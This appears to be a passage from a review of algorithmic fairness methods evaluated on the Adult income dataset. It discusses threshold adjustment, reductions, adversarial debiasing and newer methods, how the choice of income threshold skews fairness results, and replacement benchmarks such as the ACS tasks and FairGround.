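This verdict applies to one version of the method. Han and colleagues used gradient reversal without the projection that Celis and Keswani found helpful on Adult. They also tried adversary weights only up to 4, whereas Zhao and Gordon's network came close to parity on Adult at a weight of 5. The two weights may not be on the same scale, but a range that suits one method can easily miss the useful settings of another. Han and colleagues also trained all methods on the same schedule, which may not suit two models that have to improve at similar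 rates. Still, *Through the Data Management Lens* used a different implementation and also got a disappointing result, so a developer has good reason to expect difficulty with the method.

The benchmark ranks methods on parity. Its main plots show accuracy against the gap in positive predictions and against the area between the two groups' score distributions. HSIC targets exactly these two disparities. It did best on tabular data but less well on images, and the plots don't show whether it would also lead on equalized odds. The results for Adult appear as curves, so readers can't tell exactly how much accuracy is lost at a given gap.

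Han and colleagues justify the project by listing the accuracies that five earlier papers reported on Adult or German Credit. The Adult figures differ by as much as 17 percentage points, far more accuracy than most fairness methods lose. They blame inconsistent data preparation and splits. Those surely contribute, but one of the listed accuracies is about 68%, well below the 75% from always predicting the lower income class. Dropping records or merging categories is unlikely to push a classifier trained for accuracy that low. More likely, the papers used different methods and enforced fairness to different degrees. If so, preparing the data the same way would leave much of the spread in place.

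### Yes-or-no decisions and scores

ABCFair, the 2024 benchmark by Defrance and colleagues, comes closest to the comparison that the Adult literature lacks, although it doesn't include Adult. For each of ten methods, it reports the best performance among the settings that keep the fairness gap below a fixed limit. The methods include Zemel and colleagues' prototypes, LAFTR, the reductions method and thresholds. The main results come from newer census records, where the task is to predict whether someone has public health insurance.

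The ranking depended on the classifier's output. Thresholds did very well when the output was a yes-or-no decision. The strictest test considered sex, age and race in turn, and required each group's rate of positive predictions to differ from the overall rate by no more than a tenth of that rate. Thresholds met this limit with an accuracy of 77.5%, compared with 78.8% for the unconstrained network. The only other method to meet it was reductions, with an accuracy of about 50%.

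Thresholds ranked near the bottom when classifiers had to deliver scores, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen member of the positive class gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the negative class. The unconstrained network had an AUROC of 81.2%, and thresholds lowered it to 69.5% when the limit applied to the two sexes. Most of this drop comes from replacing scores with yes-or-no decisions, rather than from fairness. A yes-or-no output can't rank people who get the same decision, and its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy. Using a single threshold for everyone would cause a similar drop. The result matters to a bank whose loan officers want to see a score, but it isn't evidence that thresholds lose more accuracy than other methods.

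The reductions method lost 6.5 points of accuracy even at fairness limits so loose that the unconstrained network nearly met them. The fairness constraint can't explain that loss either. *Through the Data Management Lens* and Agarwal and colleagues both report much smaller losses, so this one probably comes from how the benchmark trained the method or drew its random predictions.

The prototypes met the stricter limits on scores only with an AUROC of 63%. A penalty called Fairret gave the best results on scores, and one version of it lost no performance at any limit. The same three researchers had developed Fairret, so in this part of the benchmark they were testing their own method.

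Defrance and colleagues also examined whether an accuracy loss is real. They used records of 856 pupils with two sets of labels, people's guesses about who would succeed at school and what actually happened, and trained classifiers on the guesses. Fairer classifiers were less accurate when tested against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when tested against the actual outcomes. The methods with the best trade-off on the guesses did worse on the outcomes. The dataset is small, but it shows that a ranking can reverse when the labels are biased. Nobody can repeat this check on Adult, because it has only one set of labels.

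### New methods and their chosen rivals

Most Adult results published in 2026 come from papers that introduce a method and compare it with others. Sakata and Fukuchi's method, for example, narrowly outperformed group-specific thresholds, and their comparison did at least include a strong competing method.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, propose a pair of methods called OptFair. One retrains the classifier with adjusted costs, much like the reductions method, and the other adjusts finished scores. Neither needs a person's sex at decision time. For parity, the second method changes the estimated probability of each class i to

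η_i(x) + Σ_a λ_{i,a} × (1 − p_a(x) / ω_a)

where η_i(x) is the original probability, p_a(x) the estimated chance that a person with features x belongs to group a, ω_a that group's share of the population and λ a learned number. Suppose that λ is −0.1 for women in the positive class and zero elsewhere, and that a third of the people are women. Someone whose record looks 90% likely to be a woman's gains 0.17, and someone whose record looks 5% likely loses 0.085. The method thus replaces recorded sex with a guess. This avoids disparate treatment in the formal sense, but it misfires for people whose records are untypical of their sex.

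The OptFair team trained a logistic regression on 60% of the Adult records and plotted accuracy against the gap. OptFair had better curves overall than its four in-processing rivals, one of which was adversarial debiasing. The team left out the original reductions method because it handles only two classes, along with methods that use the protected attribute for each decision, such as group-specific thresholds. Excluding these methods is sensible in a paper about many classes, but on a two-class task like Adult it removes the rivals that other studies found hardest to beat and leaves weaker ones such as adversarial debiasing.

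The team also reports that some equalized-odds classifiers on Adult were more accurate than the unconstrained one, and attributes this to the removal of bias. That explanation is doubtful, because the test labels come from the same records as the training labels and so share any bias in them. Chance or a poorly fitted baseline would be a simpler explanation.

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, use an even simpler method. They run a trained classifier twice for each person, once with the person recorded as a woman and once as a man, and average the two scores. A woman with scores of 0.45 and 0.53 gets 0.49, and so does a man with the same other features. They tested the method on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, with three types of model on each. The gap in positive predictions fell by up to 38%, and accuracy stayed within half a point of the original.

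"Up to" refers to the best of nine combinations, so the figure can't be taken as the result for Adult. The improvement there is probably smaller, because averaging removes only the direct effect of the sex column, and in *Learning to Ignore* even leaving that column out didn't narrow the gap on Adult. Arévalo and Oliva prove that their method reaches perfect parity under certain assumptions, but any such proof requires that the remaining features contain no information about sex that affects the score, and on Adult they contain a great deal. The method takes little compute and removes disparate treatment, but it is a weak remedy for a gap of 17 points.

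### The families side by side

The accuracies and gaps in the table come from *Through the Data Management Lens*, because no other study gives figures for so many families on Adult with comparable base models. They are rounded to whole points, so a difference of one point between two methods means little. Each row reflects one setting, and a different setting could change its figures by several points. "Ratio" is the lower group's rate of positive predictions divided by the higher group's. Cells are empty where the published results on Adult appear only as curves or where the experiments differ too much to compare.

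| Family | Criterion | Accuracy lost | Gap left | Sex needed for each decision | Ease of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained logistic regression | None | 0 points | Ratio 0.27; FNR 9 points, FPR 8 points | No | |
| Covariance constraint | Demographic parity | 8 points | Ratio 0.95 | No | Moderate: the limit must be checked against the real gap |
| Covariance constraint | Equalized odds | 2 points | FNR 7 points, FPR 2 points | No | Moderate: the solver can also fail |
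| Adversarial debiasing | Equalized odds | 4 points | FNR 9 points, FPR 0 points | Only if sex is an input | Hard: results scatter between settings |
| LAFTR representation | Demographic parity | 5 points | Ratio 0.95 | Only if the encoder uses it | Moderate: a larger weight usually narrows the gap |
| Prototype representation | Demographic parity | | | Only if feature weights differ by sex | Hard: three weights to balance |
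| HSIC penalty | Demographic parity | | | No | Fairly easy: one weight |
| Reductions method | Demographic parity | 4 points | Ratio 0.90 | No | Fairly easy: the developer sets a limit on the gap |
| Reductions method | Equalized odds | 3 points | FNR 4 points, FPR 1 point | No | Fairly easy: the developer sets a limit on the gap |
| Random correction of finished predictions | Equalized odds | 6 points | FNR 10 points, FPR 7 points, probably reversed | Yes | |
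| Group-specific thresholds on scores | Either | | | Yes | Easy: the developer sets the gap without retraining |

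## Judging how far a result on Adult carries

Every gap and every accuracy loss measured on Adult depends on the income threshold that separates low from high earners. The public files record only whether income is above or below $50,000, so testing another threshold requires going back to the census records. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) used those records to vary the threshold and found that $50,000 is an unusually convenient choice.

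### Rebuilding Adult with exact incomes

The notes on Adult give its source only as a 1994 census database, and the Census Bureau publishes several. The documentation of a related dataset led Ding and colleagues to the Current Population Survey, which covers about 60,000 households, and its yearly supplement on income. For each column of Adult, they picked likely candidates from the supplement's more than 400 variables and translated the codes. They kept a candidate only if every Adult record still had an exact match on that column and all the columns matched so far. This worked for 13 of the 15 columns, counting income. Country of origin matched once they recoded Russia and Guyana as unknown, but the survey weight never matched. Without the weight as a filter, they ended up with 49,531 records, compared with Adult's 48,842.

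The median US income in 1994 was $26,000. About 24% of the whole population earned more than the $50,000 threshold, compared with about 12% of Black people and 11% of women.

Ding and colleagues then trained gradient-boosted trees at income thresholds from $6,000 to about $70,000, and applied Zemel and colleagues' prototypes, the reductions method and group-specific decision thresholds. Enforcing either demographic parity or equal opportunity lowered accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000, though they plot these results without giving exact figures. They tuned the prototypes only at $50,000, which may explain some of that method's changes at other income thresholds. They ran the reductions method on default settings throughout, so tuning at $50,000 can't explain its results.

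### Why a high threshold makes fairness cheap

When few members of a group are positive, a classifier can predict "no" for nearly all of them and still be accurate. The unconstrained classifier of Zhang and colleagues makes 385 errors on the 5,421 women in the test set. If it predicted "no" for every woman, it would make 590 errors, misclassifying every high-earning woman. Yet its overall accuracy would fall by only 1.3 points, to 84.8%, slightly above that of their debiased classifier.

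The same arithmetic limits how much accuracy a developer must give up to reach parity. Predicting the lower class for everyone always achieves parity, and on the official test set it lowers accuracy by 9.6 points. If half of the people were positive and a classifier were 80% accurate, doing this would lower accuracy by 30 points. Methods that narrow the gap by making fewer positive predictions, as resampling did in *Through the Data Management Lens*, can therefore reach parity with a smaller loss of accuracy at the $50,000 threshold than they could at one near the median.

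Enforcing equal opportunity adds few errors for a related reason. Only 3,256 of the 10,860 men are high earners, so lowering the men's true positive rate by 8.2 points to match the women's adds about 270 false negatives. If half of the men were high earners, it would add about 445.

Some results look worse at a high threshold. When the reductions method enforced parity, the gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the threshold rose. At a very low threshold almost everyone is positive, so men's and women's base rates are nearly equal and parity hardly conflicts with equal true positive rates. At $50,000 the men's base rate is 2.75 times the women's, so equal shares of positive predictions require very different true positive rates. The threshold probably explains part of the 29-point gap that *Through the Data Management Lens* found after training this method for parity. High thresholds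 also leave few positive people to test on, so the equal opportunity results are too uncertain to compare methods meaningfully.

The threshold also reverses the common pattern of models doing worse on disadvantaged groups. Ding and colleagues report that a logistic regression on Adult is 85% accurate overall, but 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for Black people. Someone who checked only accuracy by group would conclude that Adult classifiers serve women especially well.

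### Five replacement tasks

Ding and colleagues built new tasks from the American Community Survey (ACS), which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year and which people must answer by law. Their software package, folktables, downloads the records and lets users define tasks of their own. The figures are for the whole US in 2018:

| Task | What the classifier predicts | Records | Accuracy of always predicting the larger class | Accuracy of gradient boosting |
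|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | Income over $50,000, among working people | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| ACSPublicCoverage | Public health insurance, among people under 65 with low incomes | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| ACSMobility | Same address as a year ago, among young adults | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| ACSEmployment | Being employed | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
| ACSTravelTime | A commute of more than 20 minutes | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

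ACSIncome keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can stand in for Adult, but US consumer prices rose by about 70% between 1994 and 2018, so $50,000 in 2018 was worth roughly $30,000 in 1994 money. About 37% of the people in ACSIncome earn more than the threshold, compared with 24% in Adult. Switching to ACSIncome therefore also moves the threshold closer to the middle of the income distribution, where enforcing fairness tends to reduce accuracy more.

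The gaps between women and men are smaller on ACSIncome, however. *FFB* trained the same kind of unconstrained network on Adult and on 195,665 ACSIncome records. The gap in positive predictions was 16.7 points on Adult and 9.1 on ACSIncome, and the gap in true positive rates was 7.9 points on Adult and 1.8 on ACSIncome. A method that reduces the true positive rate gap on Adult to two points would have almost nothing to correct on ACSIncome. The larger dataset does make the measurement much steadier, as the standard deviation of the true positive rate gap between runs was 2.9 points on Adult and 0.4 on ACSIncome.

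Some replacement tasks are poor tests of some fairness criteria. On ACSEmployment, the network's gap in positive predictions between the sexes was only 0.6 points, so any method would seem to achieve parity, and *FFB* advises against using the task. But the gap in false positive rates was about 10 points, so the task is a reasonable test for equalized odds. The parity gap also depends on the choice of records and model. A logistic regression in *Same Model, Different People* (2026) had a gap of 8.8 points on the same task.

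### Other states and other years

The new tasks cover the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018, giving 255 datasets per task. Ding and colleagues used them to run the same experiment in many places, mostly on ACSIncome with race as the protected attribute.

Group-specific thresholds for parity lowered accuracy by less than one point in some states and by nearly five in others. The prototypes narrowed the gap by about 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. A single dataset can't show this variation, so a two-point accuracy loss on Adult gives little idea of the loss a lender in a particular state should expect.

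Moving a finished classifier is riskier still. Trees trained in one state and tested in another could gain or lose accuracy, and the gap between groups could widen or narrow. A classifier that met parity in its training state often failed to meet it in another. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) later found a more orderly pattern with five methods trained on California's ACSPublicCoverage records and tested in eight states. The paper's method had the most equal error rates in every state, but it predicted insurance coverage worse than the other methods in Florida, Georgia and Texas. Coverage rates in these data are nearly the same for all groups, so keeping the error rates close was easier than it would be for income.

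Results varied less over time than between places. Tree-based models trained on US-wide records from 2014 lost a little accuracy on each later year up to 2018, while the gap in positive predictions stayed almost constant, with or without a fairness method. But four years of stability is weak evidence that a gap measured in 1994 still holds.

Ding and colleagues' comparison over the longer period is harder to interpret. The difference between white and Black people's true positive rates was 11.5 points on the rebuilt Adult and 14.8 on ACSIncome from 2018. They conclude that more data and social progress don't automatically shrink such gaps, which is a fair warning. But the survey, the features and the real value of the threshold also changed, so the two figures can't show whether the underlying disparity grew.

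### Which conclusions about methods survived

A developer must also decide whether to correct one national classifier or a separate one for each state. Ding and colleagues tried both on ACSIncome, measuring the gap as white people's rate of positive predictions minus Black people's:

| Method | Accuracy, one US classifier | Gap | Accuracy, one classifier per state | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained trees | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
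| Prototypes | 78.7% | 16.6 points | 79.4% | 14.0 points |
| Group-specific thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 points | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

The prototypes' good results on Adult did not carry over to the national test, where they lost 3.0 points of accuracy while narrowing the gap by 1.1 points. Changing each group's threshold still worked there, closing the gap with a loss of 2.5 points. Ding and colleagues conjecture that no method for parity or equal error rates will beat threshold adjustment on any of their datasets, because well-tuned trees already predict about as well as the features allow. Cruz and Hardt's later experiment on data from the same census source supports this conjecture.

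The impression that fairness barely reduces accuracy came partly from results on Adult. Agarwal and colleagues found that most methods closed much or all of the fairness gap on Adult with little loss of accuracy, but this can't be assumed to hold at other income thresholds or in every state.

Fixed rankings of methods held up worst across datasets. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) collected 44 datasets under the name FairGround and combined them with the available protected attributes to make 136 test cases. They ran seven fairness methods and a plain logistic regression on each case with five splits, for 5,440 models in all. Prototypes, adversarial debiasing and the grid-search version of reductions tended to rank well, but their positions varied considerably and no method won consistently. The prototypes sometimes failed to produce a usable result. In a large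 share of runs, a method changed accuracy or the gap by no more than one point.

These rankings don't refute the case for thresholds, because Simson and colleagues compared each method with the plain model without holding the permitted gap fixed. They also call the experiments illustrative. Their most useful finding comes from a further model, which they trained to predict each method's effect from features of the dataset. How well the other columns predict the protected attribute was influential for all seven methods, while differences in base rates mattered a lot for some methods and hardly at all for others. Adult has columns such as "relationship" that strongly predict sex, and a wide difference in base rates, so its results should carry over best to data that share both traits.

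### What the label can stand for

Even with a better threshold and more records, nobody would act on the predictions. As *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues, calling a prediction fair is misleading unless one also says how it becomes a decision, because fairness depends on both the prediction and the decision rule.

The unconstrained classifier wrongly predicts a high income for 9.2% of low-earning men and 2.5% of low-earning women. This difference favours men if a positive prediction brings a loan, but hurts them if the prediction cuts off a subsidy for people on low incomes.

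Even in lending, equal error rates for income don't imply equal error rates for creditworthiness. Suppose there are 100 high earners and 100 low earners of each sex, and a lender approves 60 of the high earners and 10 of the low earners of each sex. These decisions satisfy equalized odds with respect to income. Suppose also that 90 of the high earners of each sex would repay, along with 60 of the low-earning women and 30 of the low-earning men. If approval is unrelated to repayment within each income class, the lender approves 40% of the women who would repay and 47.5% of the men who would. Results about income carry over even less well to hiring, since a person's present income is at best a rough sign of how well they would do a different job.

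The label is also an imperfect record of income. Fabris and colleagues point out that people tend to under-report it in household surveys. If one sex did so more than the other, the measured error rates would be off by different amounts for men and women.

Some philosophers would object to equalized odds even if the labels were perfect. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) holds that everyone should face the same chance of a prediction error, whatever their true class. After debiasing, Zhang and colleagues' classifier meets equalized odds because it misclassifies about 44% of high earners and 7% of low earners among both men and women. High earners are still about six times as likely as low earners to be misclassified. Whether this difference matters depends on how each kind of mistake would affect a person, which can't be determined for Adult.

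### Why researchers still use it

The best argument for using Adult is that so many other researchers have used it. Ding and colleagues trace its first use in fairness research to 2009, and researchers can still evaluate a method from that time on the same 16,281 test records as one from 2026. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, grant that common benchmarks make methods comparable, though they doubt that the findings generalize. In practice, researchers prepare the data differently, which removes much of this comparability.

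Adult also has merits. The original survey aimed to represent the US population, and trained interviewers collected the answers. Fabris and colleagues add that using a familiar dataset at least shows that nobody made up the data to fit the algorithm. Adult's unequal base rates can also expose mistakes that would go unnoticed with more balanced data, such as the flaw in the covariance formula printed in 2017.

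COMPAS and German Credit, the other long-popular datasets, also have serious faults. COMPAS records who was arrested again, which depends on policing as well as on crime. German Credit uses the same code for single men and for married, divorced or separated women, so sex can't be recovered from the data.

Recent surveys show that fairness researchers habitually use Adult. Its share is 77% in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, and it appears in 33 of the 48 works in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024), which covers models trained across many separate data holders.

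The review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues reports that about 20% of the studies it covers use Adult, but its own list shows Adult in 9 of 16. The 20% is Adult's share of all dataset uses in the list, and one study can use several datasets. These surveys all include many older papers and cover different fields, so they can't show whether use of Adult is falling. Some new work still uses it, such as *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), which tests methods for reducing bias on just three datasets, including Adult.

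### What newer studies do instead

Many researchers now use Adult alongside other data. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) pairs it with ACSIncome, with the ACSIncome threshold set at the median, about $38,000, which avoids the problem of a small positive class. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses ACS data for its main tests and includes Adult in a supplementary set of 12 tasks to check whether the results hold beyond that source. The results held, and the improvement in fairness was even larger on the supplementary tasks. This is a sensible use of an old benchmark, because agreement across sources is more useful than another good result on Adult.

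Records of real decisions are closer to what fairness methods are meant for. *Same Model, Different People* includes US mortgage data, on which a logistic regression's positive prediction rates for the two sexes differed by 3.3 points, with a ratio of 0.96, compared with 17.2 points and 0.32 on Adult. A lender therefore can't use Adult to estimate the size of its own problem, or even assume that it has one of the same kind. But the mortgage data record what lenders decided, not whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so their labels are suspect too. Datasets with both a biased label and a true one would help, but Defrance and colleagues note that these are rare and often small.

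FairGround addresses this problem with a varied collection of 44 datasets. Since few people can run every test case, Simson and colleagues also select smaller collections of 5 and 22 cases, chosen so that the methods' results are as weakly correlated across cases as possible. A method that does well on all the cases in a collection has therefore passed several different tests. Still, nearly 60% of the datasets come from the United States, and Simson and colleagues warn against a benchmarking culture that reduces fairness to scores.

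Some of the better datasets also go unused because they are too large. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses 36 of the FairGround datasets, including Adult and small versions of the five ACS tasks, but leaves out the full ACS files and the mortgage records for this reason.
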